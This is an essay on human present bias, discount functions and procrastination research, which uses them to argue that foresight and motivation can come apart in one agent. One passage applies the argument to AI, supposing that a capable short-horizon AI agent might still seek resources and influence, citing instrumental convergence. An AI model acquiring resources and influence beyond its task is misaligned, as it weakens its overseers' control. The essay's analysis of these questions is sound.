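# Human present bias as evidence that foresight and motivation come apart

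## What does it mean for foresight and motivation to come apart?

Present bias is the extra weight people give to what happens now, beyond any steady discounting of later dates. Economists use it to explain why people put off saving, dieting and dull work that they themselves think is worth doing. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015), in *Present Bias*, trace the idea back at least to the ancient Greeks, though it took hold in economics only after David Laibson's 1994 dissertation. Present bias also interests people who try to guess what capable AI systems will care about, because humans look like a well-studied example of an agent that can see far ahead and still acts for the near term.

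A woman of thirty has a steady job and no pension. She can work out that saving 200 a month at 5 per cent interest would give her about 227,000 by the time she is sixty-five. She also knows what it is like to grow old on very little, because she has watched an aunt do it. On payday she spends the 200, and she does the same the next month.

"Not thinking about the future" can mean several things. One is lacking foresight of consequences, the ability to predict what an action will lead to, including far in the future. She seems to have this ability. In *The Positive Theory of Capital*, the Austrian economist Böhm-Bawerk (1889) pointed out that providing for the future requires predicting both what one will want and feel at a later date and what today's steps will have led to by then. So a saver could calculate compound interest correctly and still have a poor idea of what it is to be old and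 short of money.

Self-prediction, or predicting one's own later choices, is a different skill. The woman may feel sure that she will start saving in January. If she spends the money again in January, her forecast about herself was wrong, even though her forecast about the pension was still right. Economists call people naive if they expect to have no present bias later and sophisticated if they predict their later bias correctly, and most people are somewhere in between.

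Motivation is the weight an outcome carries when she chooses. She could predict both her old age and her own January perfectly and still give them little weight compared with a weekend away.

A person or an AI system has two horizons. The capability horizon is how far ahead the agent can successfully model, plan and carry out tasks. The motivational horizon is how far ahead outcomes still matter enough to change what the agent chooses. The woman can model thirty-five years ahead, but her choices on payday depend mostly on the coming week. Neither horizon reduces neatly to a number of days. Carrying out a long plan takes persistence, so a person who drops every plan after a week may lack motivation, ability or both. And how far ahead the woman cares depends on the stakes. Certain destitution in ten years might well change what she does tonight, but a slightly smaller pension would not.

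### Discount functions

A discount function gives the weight, between 0 and 1, that an agent puts on an outcome at each delay. To value a plan, the agent multiplies each period's utility (roughly, satisfaction) by the weight for that delay and adds up the results. Paul Samuelson proposed the standard version in 1937, but called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people behave that way. In *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (2002), Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue attribute the model's success to its simplicity and its similarity to compound interest, since no empirical research had shown it to be valid.

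With D for the weight and t for the delay, the three functions that matter here are:

- Exponential, which is Samuelson's: D(t) = δᵗ. Each further period cuts the weight by the same proportion, 1 − δ.
- Hyperbolic: D(t) = 1/(1 + kt). The weight falls quickly at first and then more and more slowly. At delay t the rate of fall is k/(1 + kt).
- β–δ: D(0) = 1, and D(t) = βδᵗ for every later period. Everything later than now takes a single markdown, β, and after that the discounting is steady.

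Psychologists who worked with animals in the 1960s and 1970s proposed the hyperbolic form. Ericson and Laibson (2018), in *Intertemporal Choice*, credit the β–δ form to Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak, who used it in 1968 to describe how one generation weighs the welfare of the next. Laibson and others later applied it to one person at different times. According to O'Donoghue and Rabin, economists adopted it largely because it is easy to work with. Many now think it also describes people better, because nearly all the unusual impatience concerns the present moment, but O'Donoghue and Rabin admit that there is little evidence directly comparing the two forms.

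The β–δ form produces a preference reversal that the exponential form cannot. Suppose β = 0.7 and δ = 1, with a day as the period, and someone chooses between 100 units of satisfaction today and 110 tomorrow. Today's 100 counts in full and tomorrow's 110 counts as 0.7 × 110 = 77, so the person takes the 100. If both options are moved thirty days into the future, the 100 on day 30 counts as 70 and the 110 on day 31 counts as 77, so the person prefers to wait. But when day 30 arrives, the comparison is again 100 against 77, and the person takes the 100.

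Economists call it time inconsistency when someone plans one thing for a future date but prefers another when the date comes, despite having learned nothing new. Exponential discounting rules this out. If the choice is between 100 on one day and 110 the next, a thirty-day wait multiplies the value of both options by δ³⁰, where δ is the daily discount factor, so the comparison is always 100 against 110δ. Hyperbolic discounting allows the preference to reverse. With k = 0.2 a day, 110 tomorrow is worth about 92 today, so the person prefers 100 now. Thirty days ahead, the same person prefers the 110, because it is worth 15.3 and the 100 is worth 14.3.

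Present bias applies to discomfort as well as rewards. Ericson and Laibson use the example of choosing between exercise and a nap. Suppose exercise causes 8 units of discomfort immediately and brings 10 units of health later, again with β = 0.7 and δ = 1. Exercising today is then worth −8 + 0.7 × 10 = −1, so the person naps. Exercising tomorrow is worth 0.7 × (−8 + 10) = 1.4, so the person plans to exercise tomorrow.

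These numbers stand for satisfaction or discomfort, not sums of money, as O'Donoghue and Rabin insist. Someone who has savings or can borrow has little reason to care which day a payment arrives, so their choice between dated payments may reveal nothing about how they weigh the future.

A change of mind isn't always a reversal in this sense, either. A person who skips planned exercise after twisting an ankle is responding to new information. *Time consistency and stationarity* gives a subtler case, in which someone likes an occasional glass of wine but not wine every day. This person wants wine today, having had none yesterday, but wants none in ten days' time, because they will have had wine the day before. The two preferences differ because of what the person drinks the day before, although wanting wine today can look like impatience. When the tenth day comes, the person still wants no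 wine, so the earlier and later preferences for that day agree.

### Three kinds of short motivation

An agent that "cares mainly about the near term" might discount steeply at a constant rate, be present-biased but patient over the long run, or give no weight to anything after a fixed cutoff. These agents would behave very differently. The table shows how much weight each puts today on an outcome at four delays, with a hyperbolic discounter for comparison. The parameters are illustrative.

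| | 1 day | 30 days | 1 year | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steep constant discounting (δ = 0.99 a day) | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.026 | about 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Hyperbolic (k = 0.01 a day) | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.22 | 0.027 |
| Present bias, patient long run (β = 0.7, δ = 1) | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Hard cutoff after 30 days | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The top row comes from an argument by O'Donoghue and Rabin. If a man cares 1 per cent less about tomorrow than about today, and discounts at a constant rate, he must care only 0.026 times as much about a year from now as about today. Nobody, they write, cares forty times more about now than about next year. A daily difference of 0.1 per cent gives a more plausible yearly weight of 0.69, but he must then also care only 0.69 times as much about the eighth year from now as about the seventh, and people don't feel that way about distant years. They conclude that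 any noticeable impatience over a day or a week counts against constant discounting and fits present bias.

Human impatience looks like the row of 0.70s. Ericson and Laibson report that typical estimates put β well below 1 and δ close to 1. Someone with these values gives less weight to everything later than now, but hardly distinguishes next month from the next decade. If the woman without a pension fits this description, she would divide money between next year and her retirement much as a patient person would, and would go wrong only when one of the options is immediate.

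Even a bias this mild can explain a whole working life without saving. She has 420 monthly paydays between thirty and sixty-five, and the bias applies to each one because it is in the present when it comes. If she slightly prefers spending to saving every time, she reaches sixty-five with nothing, even though she never valued her old age at less than 70 per cent of the present. O'Donoghue and Rabin similarly warn that an economist who models a month's figures as one decision will infer enormous impatience if those figures reflect thirty daily decisions, each with a slight bias.

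Agents that discount the future steeply but at a constant rate don't have this problem. They neglect the future consistently, so they never plan to be more patient next month, and their later selves agree with their earlier plans. An agent that cares about everything up to a fixed date, and nothing beyond it, will also keep to its plans. If the agent instead always cares about only the next thirty days, its preferences shift in the opposite direction to a human's. A large benefit forty days away counts for nothing today but a great deal two weeks from now, so the agent grows more patient as the benefit gets closer.

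### Weak imagination or weak will

Writers have disagreed for nearly three centuries about what goes wrong on payday. People may underestimate how much the future will matter to them, or they may foresee it well enough and give in to temptation anyway.

Sugden (2021), in *Hume's experimental psychology and the idea of erroneous preferences*, reads section 3.2.7 of David Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) as saying that people's preference between a smaller, sooner good and a larger, later one reverses as the sooner one approaches, because nearness affects desire. In section 2.3.7, Hume explains that to think of a distant object, the mind has to cross all the space between, and its attention keeps returning to the present, which weakens the idea. Although this may sound like weak imagination, Hume also held that only beliefs can be true or false, so a person who wants the nearer thing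 more has made no mistake about the farther one. Sugden argues that Hume mistakenly departed from this view in his account of justice, where he treats short-sighted choices as errors against a person's true preference.

According to Frederick and colleagues, nineteenth-century economists disagreed about why people favor the present. William Stanley Jevons and his son Herbert thought that people care only about how they feel now, and save only when the pleasure of looking forward outweighs what they give up. On that view, patience depends largely on how well a person can imagine the future. Nassau Senior assumed that people would naturally care equally about the present and the future, and attributed their favoring the present to the pain of self-denial, which he counted among "the most painful exertions of the human will".

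Böhm-Bawerk thought that both sides were right. He gave three grounds for undervaluing the future: people picture their later wants incompletely, their will is defective, and life is short and uncertain. He considered the last a minor factor for healthy people over ordinary spans of time. His example of defective will was the "good fellow" who spends his whole salary on the day he gets it, knowing well the privations that will follow. Böhm-Bawerk blamed this "not on want of knowledge, but on defect of will". He also noticed that weakness of will can make a great difference between an enjoyment available now and a later one, but little or no difference between a distant enjoyment and a more distant one. This pattern is close to the β–δ form, which appeared nearly eighty years later.

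But Böhm-Bawerk added that psychologists might show that the defect of will is only a variety of the defect of imagination, in that the man knows about next week's hunger in a general way but the thought is not vivid enough to move him. He wrote that this made no difference for his purposes as an economist, but it matters for whether foresight and motivation can separate. If the man misjudges how bad next week will be, his foresight is poor, and his choice may be perfectly consistent with what he predicts. If he judges it correctly and the judgment doesn't move him, he has foresight without the matching motivation. The faint thought that Böhm-Bawerk describes seems to belong with the second case, because a man who would give the right answer if asked has made the right prediction, however faintly he imagines it. The wants that never come to mind at all belong with the first.

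The best-known phrase in the dispute comes from Arthur Pigou. *The Economics of Welfare* (1920) says that people prefer present pleasures to equal and perfectly certain future ones because "our telescopic faculty is defective" and the future appears on a reduced scale. Pigou took as proof the fact that past pleasures shrink in the same way. The phrase suggests bad eyesight, and readers usually take him to mean that people imagine the future weakly, but the chapter around it is less clear. It concerns cases in which the strength of a desire doesn't match the satisfaction it will bring, and Pigou says there that he does not merely mean mistaken expectations about that satisfaction. His worked example also isn't present bias, because the person in it discounts at a constant 5 per cent a year. That person will work for a reward ten years away only if the effort yields about 1.63 times what it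 would yield now.

Peart (2000), in *Irrationality and intertemporal choice in early neoclassical thought*, finds that Jevons, Irving Fisher, Alfred Marshall and Pigou all took the preference for present consumption as evidence of defective "foresight" or "will power". Both explanations have persisted. Some recent theories have revived the foresight explanation in statistical form, attributing apparent impatience to noisy estimates of what the future is worth.

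### The argument from people to AI agents

The reasoning that leads from all this to artificial intelligence has four steps:

1. People often foresee the distant costs of what they choose.
2. They give those costs little weight when they choose.
3. So foresight and motivation can separate in one agent.
4. So a capable AI agent might plan far ahead and yet care mainly about the near term.

The first premise is factual, so researchers can test it by asking people what they expect to happen and comparing the answers with what does happen. The foresight has to be present at the moment of choice. A man who understands his finances on Sunday but isn't thinking about them at all on payday is a poor example, which is presumably why Böhm-Bawerk specified that the person is conscious of the loss "while choosing".

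The second premise is an interpretation, because researchers observe choices rather than the weights behind them, and several different causes can produce the same choice. Frederick and colleagues separate time discounting, which covers any reason for caring less about a later outcome, from time preference, a preference for having the same utility sooner. A woman who doesn't save because she doubts that the pension fund will survive is discounting in the broad sense, but she may care fully about her old age. Ericson and Laibson show that if people are unsure how likely a promised reward is to fall through, their discount rates will decline with delay, as a hyperbolic discounter's do, because each further stretch of waiting without a loss is evidence that the risk was low. Such people have no self-control problem and see no value in restricting their own future choices.

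If both premises are true of the same person at the same moment, the third step follows. One clear case would be enough to refute the idea that any agent able to foresee distant outcomes must give them matching weight. If the second premise is false, foresight and motivation might still be separable, but human procrastinators would no longer be evidence for it.

The fourth step is an analogy, and how much support it needs depends on whether "might" means that something is possible or is a forecast. Little is needed to show possibility, since if one kind of capable agent can combine long foresight with short motivation, nothing in the nature of foresight prevents another kind from doing so. A forecast also requires a reason to think that whatever makes people impatient, or something with the same effect, is at work when developers train an AI system. Present-biased people still give the distant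 future most of its weight, at least with numbers like those in the table, so they are not an example of the hard cutoff that an AI agent indifferent to everything after next month would have. Short motivation also wouldn't settle how such an agent behaves. It might still want resources and influence to use within the month, as we would expect from the thesis of instrumental convergence (that agents with very different goals would seek the same means).

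## How can someone who foresees the cost of delay still delay?

The argument from people to AI agents requires at least a coherent description of someone who correctly foresees the harm of waiting and waits anyway. Economists have had such a description since the 1950s. In it, a person can know all the consequences of delay and still delay, because the delay comes entirely from how much weight the person gives each date when choosing.

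Strotz (1956) posed this problem in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*. He imagined a man who has a fixed stock of something to consume, chooses the best way to spread it over time, and can reconsider later. Strotz deliberately left out risk and uncertainty, so nothing can surprise the man. The man will still generally break his plan, even if everything he expected about his desires and means turns out to be right.

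Someone can foresee the harm of delay and still delay because he discounts future events by their distance from today, so the weight he gives each event changes as it approaches. He might also give extra weight to champagne on 26 September because it is his birthday (Strotz's example), but that extra weight stays the same. Strotz proved that he will keep preferring his original plan only if he discounts at a constant rate. Otherwise, each day he has "a new discount function-the old one shifted forward in time". Strotz supposed that most people are born overvaluing the near future, and he called their habit of putting off unpleasant tasks until tomorrow the "mañana effect".

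A man who never notices this about himself keeps making plans and breaking them. Strotz called him a spendthrift. A man who does notice can try to restrict his later choices, or he can choose the best plan that he will actually follow.

*Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (Laibson, 1997) brought the problem into mainstream economics with the β–δ form, which Laibson called "quasi-hyperbolic". The paper treats a consumer as a series of selves, each of which controls one period's spending and is biased towards that period. The consumer foresees the conflicts between these selves, but foreseeing them doesn't remove them.

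### One report, four Saturdays

O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999), in *Doing It Now or Later*, give the example of a woman who has four weeks to write a report for work and must miss a Saturday film to write it. The films get better each week, from a mediocre one to a good one, a great one and finally one with Johnny Depp. Missing them would mean a loss of 3, 5, 8 and 13 respectively. The reward for the report is the same whenever she writes it, so it doesn't affect when she should write it. Each Saturday she can decide only whether to write it that day. Suppose β = 1/2 and δ = 1, so that she gives any later loss half the weight of an immediate one.

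If she had no present bias, she would write the report on the first Saturday and pay 3.

Suppose instead that she is present-biased and naive. On the first Saturday she compares 3 now with half of 5, which is 2.5, and goes to the cinema, fully expecting to write the report the next week. On the second she compares 5 with half of 8, which is 4, and goes again. On the third she compares 8 with half of 13, which is 6.5, and goes again. On the fourth she has to write the report and gives up 13.

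If she is sophisticated, she has the same β but reasons backwards from the last Saturday. She knows that on the third Saturday she would wait, because writing the report then would mean losing 8, while leaving it another week would feel like losing 6.5. So on the second Saturday, waiting would mean writing the report on the fourth, which feels like losing 6.5. Writing it now means losing 5, so she writes it. On the first Saturday she foresees this, so waiting means losing 5 next week, which feels like 2.5. That is less than the 3 she would lose by writing the report now, so she goes to see the mediocre film.

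All three versions of the woman know how much they would lose by writing the report on each Saturday. The naive one is wrong only about her own later choices, and by the third Saturday she is right about those too. She knows that if she waits, she must write the report the following week and miss the best film, but she still waits. That last delay increases her loss by 5, more than either of the earlier ones. The sophisticated woman is never wrong about the losses or her own choices, but she still delays and loses 5 instead of 3.

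Whether or not her choice was bad for her, she correctly predicted the cost of waiting and gave it half weight. O'Donoghue and Rabin measure her loss from an imaginary earlier date at which all four Saturdays count equally. Someone might reject that vantage point and argue that she hasn't lost anything, since on the first Saturday she does what she then prefers.

Better self-prediction can even make things worse. Suppose she has a coupon for one of the four films and no report to write. A patient person waits for the Depp film, worth 13. The naive woman plans to do the same, but on the third Saturday she takes the great film, because 8 now beats half of 13. The sophisticated woman foresees this, so on the second Saturday she would compare the good film, worth 5, with half of 8 and take the good film. Knowing that, on the first Saturday she compares the mediocre film, worth 3, with half of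 5. She uses her coupon on the mediocre film, the worst of the four, even though each step of her reasoning is correct.

Sophistication can also hide the bias. O'Donoghue and Rabin describe someone who must write a paper over a weekend, ideally on Saturday. A sophisticated person may write it on Friday night, earlier than an unbiased person would, because she predicts that on Saturday she would put it off until Sunday. An observer who saw only her work on Friday would think she was unusually patient.

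A β of 1/2 is a severe bias. With β = 0.7, nobody would put off the report, because the later cost of 5 would feel like 3.5, and writing it now costs 3. But even a mild bias can lead to a large loss if each day's delay adds only a little to the cost. Suppose β = 0.9 and a task with a distant deadline gets 5 per cent more costly each day. Doing it today costs 1, and doing it tomorrow feels like 0.9 × 1.05 = 0.945. The naive person keeps waiting, and after fifty days the task costs 11.5 times what it did at the start. The sophisticated person will accept a wait of two days, which feels like 0.992, but not one of three days, which feels like 1.042, so her delay never raises the cost by more than about 10 per cent. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove the general result for tasks with immediate costs: as β approaches 1, the sophisticated person's loss approaches zero, while the naive person's can remain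 as large as the model allows.

O'Donoghue and Rabin see some merit in the argument that someone who has broken the same promise fifty times would stop believing it. But they doubt that this always happens, because people who know they are usually over-optimistic about finishing projects are often over-optimistic about the current one too.

### A complete map and an expensive route

In 1991, the economist George Akerlof described how he had put off posting a package for months. Every morning it seemed better to send it the next day, until a friend offered to include it in a larger shipment. In *Time-Inconsistent Planning*, Kleinberg and Oren (2014) turned the story into a general model of tasks with many steps.

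In this model, a task is a map in which points are stages of progress and one-way arrows are steps, each with a cost. The agent is naive, and δ is 1. At every point, it compares all the routes to the goal, counting the cost of the next step in full and multiplying the cost of every later step by β. Multiplying the next step's cost by 1/β and leaving later costs unchanged would rank the routes the same way. The agent takes the first step of the route with the lowest total, then recalculates from the new point.

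In their opening example β is 1/2 and there are three routes. Routes B and C share their first step and then divide.

| Route | Cost of each step | True total | How it looks from the start | How the rest looks from the fork |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16, 2, 2 | 20 | 18 | – |
| B | 8, 8, 8 | 24 | 16 | 12 |
| C | 8, 2, 16 | 26 | 17 | 10 |

The present-biased agent has a complete and accurate map throughout. It sets out on route B, but at the fork it switches to C because the next step there costs 2 instead of 8. Its total cost is 26, the highest of any route. An agent with no present bias would have had a total cost of 20.

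The loss can be far larger than this. Suppose that at every point the agent can either finish the task or move on to the next point at no cost, and that finishing costs 1.9 times as much at each point as at the one before. With β = 1/2, finishing at the next point always seems to cost 0.95 times as much as finishing now, so the agent always moves on. After ten moves, finishing costs 613 times as much as it would have at the start, and after twenty, about 376,000 times as much. This ratio grows exponentially with the size of the map for any β below 1, provided that the cost of finishing grows at each point by a factor between 1 and 1/β.

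Kleinberg and Oren also prove a converse. If the ratio on a large map is exponential in the number of points, the map must contain a large copy of Akerlof's package problem, which is a long chain of points where the agent could still have gone to the goal from each one. So severely harmful delay depends on the shape of the task as well as on the bias. Even an agent with a low β does little harm to itself on a task with few chances to postpone.

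Present-biased agents can also give up halfway. For example, a task might require 1 unit of effort in the first step and 4 in the second, with a reward worth 7 at the end. With β = 1/2 again, the agent at the start counts the later effort as 2 and the reward as 3.5. The total effort seems to be 3, so the agent begins. After the first step, it counts the remaining effort as the full 4 but the reward still as 3.5, so it quits with nothing to show for the first step. *Procrastination on Long-Term Projects* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2002) finds the same pattern in its own model, where naive people start projects and don't finish them when the later stages require more effort.

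Nearly all the work that followed Kleinberg and Oren kept δ at 1. *Structural Approach to Guiding a Present-Biased Agent* (2026), which studies how a teacher or designer could alter the map to steer the agent, still describes the agent by β alone. In *Delta Matters*, Akagi and Kurashima (2026) let δ vary too, though for a narrower class of tasks. Their agent must make a set amount of progress by a deadline, such as thirty hours of exercise in a month, and earns a reward only if it does. Working faster is disproportionately tiring.

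The paper derives a threshold for β at each value of δ. An agent whose β is below the threshold will abandon some tasks partway, while an agent whose β is above it finishes every task it starts. The threshold rises as δ falls, so heavier long-run discounting makes a present-biased agent more likely to quit. If the effort of a day's work grows with the square of that day's progress, the paper's formulas put the threshold between 0.50 and 0.71 when δ is 1, and between 0.67 and 0.78 when δ is 0.5. An agent with no present bias may turn down a task whose reward is too distant, but it never quits one it has accepted, however steeply it discounts.

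Setting a present-biased agent an unreachable goal can sometimes get more work out of them than setting a reachable one, because the agent starts out intending to finish and later gives up without earning the reward. Akagi and Kurashima find that this works best when β is low and δ is high. A high δ matters because the agent has to care a good deal about a distant reward to be deceived by it.

### How well does this fit real procrastination?

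This shows that the weights alone could produce delay. Whether they do in people is an empirical question, and psychologists have studied a wider range of causes than economists have.

*Directional Asymmetry Without Timescale Dependence* gives psychology's usual definition of procrastination as voluntarily delaying something one intended to do "despite expecting to be worse off for the delay". A student who starts late because she thinks the essay will be easy isn't procrastinating in this sense. The definition therefore requires foresight, and it leaves open how much everyday lateness counts as procrastination.

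Steel (2007), in *The Nature of Procrastination*, combined 691 correlations from earlier research. The strong and consistent predictors were:

- how unpleasant the task is
- how far off its consequences are
- low self-efficacy, meaning little confidence in one's ability to do the task
- impulsiveness
- low conscientiousness, including poor self-control, distractibility and disorganisation

Neuroticism, rebelliousness and sensation seeking had only weak connections with procrastination.

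The β–δ model easily explains why people delay unpleasant tasks, which have a large immediate cost, and why impulsive people, who look like people with a low β, delay more. It has more trouble explaining why people delay more when the consequences are further away. If δ is 1, a reward next week and a reward next year get the same weight, so β can't account for the effect of distance. That takes a δ below 1 or a hyperbolic curve.

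The basic model leaves out confidence and distractibility. An economist could add confidence by multiplying the reward by the person's estimated chance of success. But then a student who puts off her essay because she expects to fail is acting on a belief about consequences, and she might care about the result as much as anyone. A distractible student may not be thinking about the essay at all that evening, in which case she isn't weighing the effort of writing it against anything.

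Differences between people are especially hard to interpret. In their 2015 review, O'Donoghue and Rabin warn against explaining them mainly by differences in present bias. They think tastes, prices or the friends people had when young are far more likely to explain why one person smokes more than another. By the same reasoning, the person in an office who procrastinates most on paperwork may simply be the one who dislikes it most.

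More direct tests measure how steeply people discount future rewards and then see who procrastinates. Zhang and Ma (2024), in *Temporal discounting predicts procrastination in the real world*, tracked people's progress through a long real-world task instead of recording only when they finished. Those who discounted more steeply procrastinated more.

*A neuro-computational account of procrastination behavior* reports a different result. The researchers measured separately how steeply about forty participants discounted rewards, punishments and effort. Only the discounting of effort predicted how often people chose "tomorrow" over "now" in the laboratory and how long they took at home to return some administrative forms. The full statistical model, which included age and gender, accounted for 24 per cent of the variation in the laboratory and 22 per cent at home. This is hard to reconcile with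 β–δ, which applies the same discount to everything that comes later. These participants seem to have discounted delayed chores in a way that they did not discount delayed punishments. The two studies may disagree because the tasks differed, since returning a form is quick and a long project has a distant payoff to discount.

*Temporal dynamics of effort discounting* found that delay made a task more attractive only when the task was demanding. The experimenters paid everyone a month after the session, whatever they chose, so only the timing of the work varied. In the β–δ model, postponing a task should always make it more attractive, by (1 − β) times the effort. For an easy task that difference is small and the experiments may have missed it, so the result counts less against the model than it first seems to.

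The β–δ model also leaves out mood. *The association between procrastination and negative emotions in healthy individuals* combines 118 effect sizes and finds moderate correlations between procrastination and depression, anxiety and stress. People might put off a task to escape the bad feeling it gives them, which would still be present bias, with the feeling counted among the task's immediate drawbacks. But they might also feel bad because they are behind. The correlations can't distinguish between these explanations, and most of the data are self-reported. Steel found only a weak link between procrastination and neuroticism, a lasting tendency towards negative emotion, which gives some reason to doubt that a gloomy temperament is the main cause.

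The evidence hardest for the simple model to explain comes from a field experiment with students in New York. In *Present-Bias, Procrastination and Deadlines in a Field Experiment*, Bisin and Hyndman (2019) paid them to alphabetize long lists of words in their own time. Some had a week to do one list for $20, and others had two weeks to do up to three lists at $15 each. Present-biased students procrastinated when they had one list but behaved much like everyone else when they had three. A fixed β doesn't explain this difference, because O'Donoghue and Rabin's theory predicts that naive people fall behind on a repeated onerous task just as they do on a single one. Bisin and Hyndman think that repeated work prompted the students to use mental deadlines and other private self-control methods. However, they identified present bias mainly from how conscientious the students said they were, which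 is an indirect measure.

The students also misjudged the work. They were told that a careful person could finish a list in an hour or less, but some took nearly two. When a list contained a mistake, they learned from the software only that there was at least one, not where it was. Many started close to the deadline, made mistakes and ran out of time, and those who gave up on one list rarely tried the next. Bisin and Hyndman conclude that students were overconfident about finishing and about persisting after a failed attempt, and they present indirect evidence that these traits are distinct from present bias. A student who starts on the last afternoon because she expects the job to take an hour has not foreseen the cost of her delay, so her lateness is no evidence that people can foresee a cost without being motivated to avoid it.

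## How strong is present bias, and do people see it coming?

The students who misjudged the alphabetizing job were late partly because they had the facts wrong. To measure present bias separately from such mistakes, an experimenter has to make sure people know what they are choosing and vary only whether the earlier of two dates is today. Economists have run dozens of experiments like this since 2012, most using a method called the convex time budget.

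James Andreoni and Charles Sprenger introduced the method. A participant divides 100 tokens, for example, between a sooner payment and a later one. Older experiments made people choose one payment or the other, but this one allows any mixture. Tokens are usually worth more money at the later date, and the experimenter varies how much more. People's responses to this interest rate show how quickly the value they place on each extra dollar falls as a payment grows, and their responses to longer waits give δ. β comes from comparing choices that differ only in whether the sooner date is today. If a man puts 60 tokens on the sooner date when it is today, but only 50 when both dates are a month later, then under the model the extra 10 reflect present bias.

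Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2021), in *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation using Convex Time Budgets*, collected 220 estimates of β from 28 articles. A β of 1 means no present bias, and about 77 per cent of the estimates were below 1. The average depends on how the estimates are combined. Giving more weight to more precise estimates produces an average of 0.99, which is almost no bias. Allowing for multiple estimates from the same study, and for the possibility that the true β differs between studies, produces 0.95, which Imai and colleagues treat as their best guess.

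That figure combines two different averages. Most of the experiments used money, and their average β is 0.98 or 0.99, depending on the method. Nine studies instead asked people to divide up tedious work, and their average is between 0.88 and 0.91. The estimates also vary widely within each group. For example, field experiments with money tended to find less present bias than laboratory ones, though it isn't clear why.

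Selective reporting may exaggerate present bias in the literature. Researchers who expect to find present bias may be slower to write up a result that shows none. Imprecise studies, whose results vary widely, would then be published mainly when they happened to show the expected bias. Imai and colleagues found that less precise estimates showed more present bias, especially in the studies of work. The strongest of their three corrections uses a line fitted through the estimates to predict what a perfectly precise study would find, which for work is 0.99, or almost no bias. The other two give 0.90 and 0.93, and Imai and colleagues settle on that range and call the selective reporting modest. But they had only 24 estimates for work, and a sceptic could reasonably prefer the strongest correction.

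A larger meta-analysis weakens the sceptic's position. Cheung, Tymula and Wang pooled 86 studies in *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting*. For money, they estimate a β of 0.938 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.905 to 0.972) after correcting for selective reporting. For everything else, they estimate 0.750 (0.643 to 0.857) and find no sign of selective reporting. People show more present bias for work than for money, but less than for things they consume.

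The period people treat as the present may also be shorter than a day. Imai and colleagues report that β was roughly 0.03 to 0.05 lower in experiments that handed over the "immediate" money before participants left than in those that paid later the same day. They also cite unpublished work by Ned Augenblick in which a few hours' delay greatly reduced present bias. An experiment that pays at 5 p.m. for choices made in the morning may therefore miss much of people's present bias.

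### Chores and cash

Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2013), in *Working Over Time*, measured present bias over money and over work in the same people. They recruited 102 Berkeley students for a seven-week study and based their main analysis on 80 of them. The work was copying rows of blurry Greek letters and clearing rows in Tetris, and a single task took a little under a minute.

In the first week, each student divided tasks between the second week and the third, and in the second week they divided them again without seeing their earlier answers. Each task they put off added between half a task and one and a half tasks to the later week, depending on the exchange rate. The experimenters then picked one of the answers at random and made the student carry it out. Students who finished everything got $100 in the seventh week however they had divided the work, so the timing of the pay could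 not affect their choices. They also had to do ten tasks of each kind every week before choosing anything, so they knew what the work was like and had to log in each week whatever they chose.

On average, the students assigned 26.6 tasks to the sooner week in advance and 24.1 when that week came, a drop of 9.3 per cent, or about two minutes' work. Augenblick and colleagues repeated the procedure over the following three weeks. Across both rounds the drop was only about 6 per cent, so in the second round alone it must have been less than one task.

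To get from tasks to β, they assumed that the unpleasantness of a day's work rises with the number of tasks, including the ten compulsory ones, raised to a power γ. When a task put off adds exactly one task a week later, a person with these preferences will choose

(sooner tasks + 10) / (later tasks + 10) = (βδ⁷)^(1/(γ − 1))

if the sooner date is today, with δ as the daily discount factor. If both dates are in the future, β drops out. The estimates were β = 0.888, δ = 1.000 and γ = 1.589. Someone with these values would plan to do 25 tasks in each week and then, when the first week came, do about 21.5 and leave 28.5.

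The same students also divided $20 between dates three weeks apart and received any immediate payment in cash. For these choices β was 0.988, which is statistically indistinguishable from 1. Including choices with a six-week wait lowered it to 0.974. The researchers classified 56 per cent of the students as present-biased over work and 33 per cent as present-biased over money. The two biases were almost uncorrelated.

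Choices between sums of money are a poor test of present bias in anyone who can save or borrow. A woman with $10 in the bank can choose $11 in three weeks over $10 today and still spend $10 tonight. Her choice shows only that she recognises a good rate of interest, however present-biased she is. A woman with an expensive overdraft might just as sensibly take the $10 today to reduce it.

People may also doubt that the later payment will arrive. Augenblick and colleagues describe an experiment by Andreoni and Sprenger in which the sooner payment was certain and the later one had an 80 per cent chance of arriving. People favoured the sooner payment. When the chances were 50 and 40 per cent, the same ratio, they became more patient. They seem to have been attracted by certainty, which researchers could mistake for present bias in an ordinary experiment.

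Experiments that use chores, such as transcribing rows of Greek letters, avoid most of these problems. Students can't put completed work in a bank as they can with money, although they can rearrange the rest of the evening around the chore or persuade a friend to do it.

Still, the explanation from banking can't be complete. The Berkeley students' choices over money implied annual discount rates of between 40 and 140 per cent, far above ordinary interest rates, though Augenblick and colleagues say their experiment was not designed to measure these rates precisely. And when Cheung, Tymula and Wang followed 697 low-income high school students in China, they found strong present bias over both money and food, with a moderate correlation between the two. Perhaps teenagers with no savings and no credit spend money when they get it, so for them receiving money is much more like receiving food.

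### Forecasting one's own choices

A second β, the believed β, describes how present-biased a person expects to be later. It is 1 for a fully naive person and equals the actual β for a fully sophisticated one. The share of their bias a person foresees is (1 − believed β) / (1 − actual β).

To estimate both numbers, an experimenter asks people to predict how much work they will choose to do on a later day, then records what they choose when that day comes. Someone who predicts that they will choose as much work on the day as they would choose for it now expects to have no bias. In *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) did this with 100 participants over seven weeks. The participants chose how many transcription tasks to do at various wages, either immediately or on different future dates. They chose 10 to 12 per cent fewer tasks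 for the present than for any future date, which gave a β of 0.83. Augenblick and Rabin estimate that participants anticipated no more than 24 per cent of their bias, which means they expected their β to be about 0.96 or higher.

Augenblick and Rabin also found that participants wanted 4 to 12 per cent fewer tasks when they had just finished working than when they were about to start. This is projection bias, the tendency to expect future tastes to resemble present ones. A tired person chooses less work for next week, even though the tiredness will have gone by then. Unlike present bias, projection bias is a mistake about consequences, because the person misjudges how unpleasant the later work will be. The effect was sometimes as large as the present bias in the same experiment, so even practised participants did not have perfect foresight.

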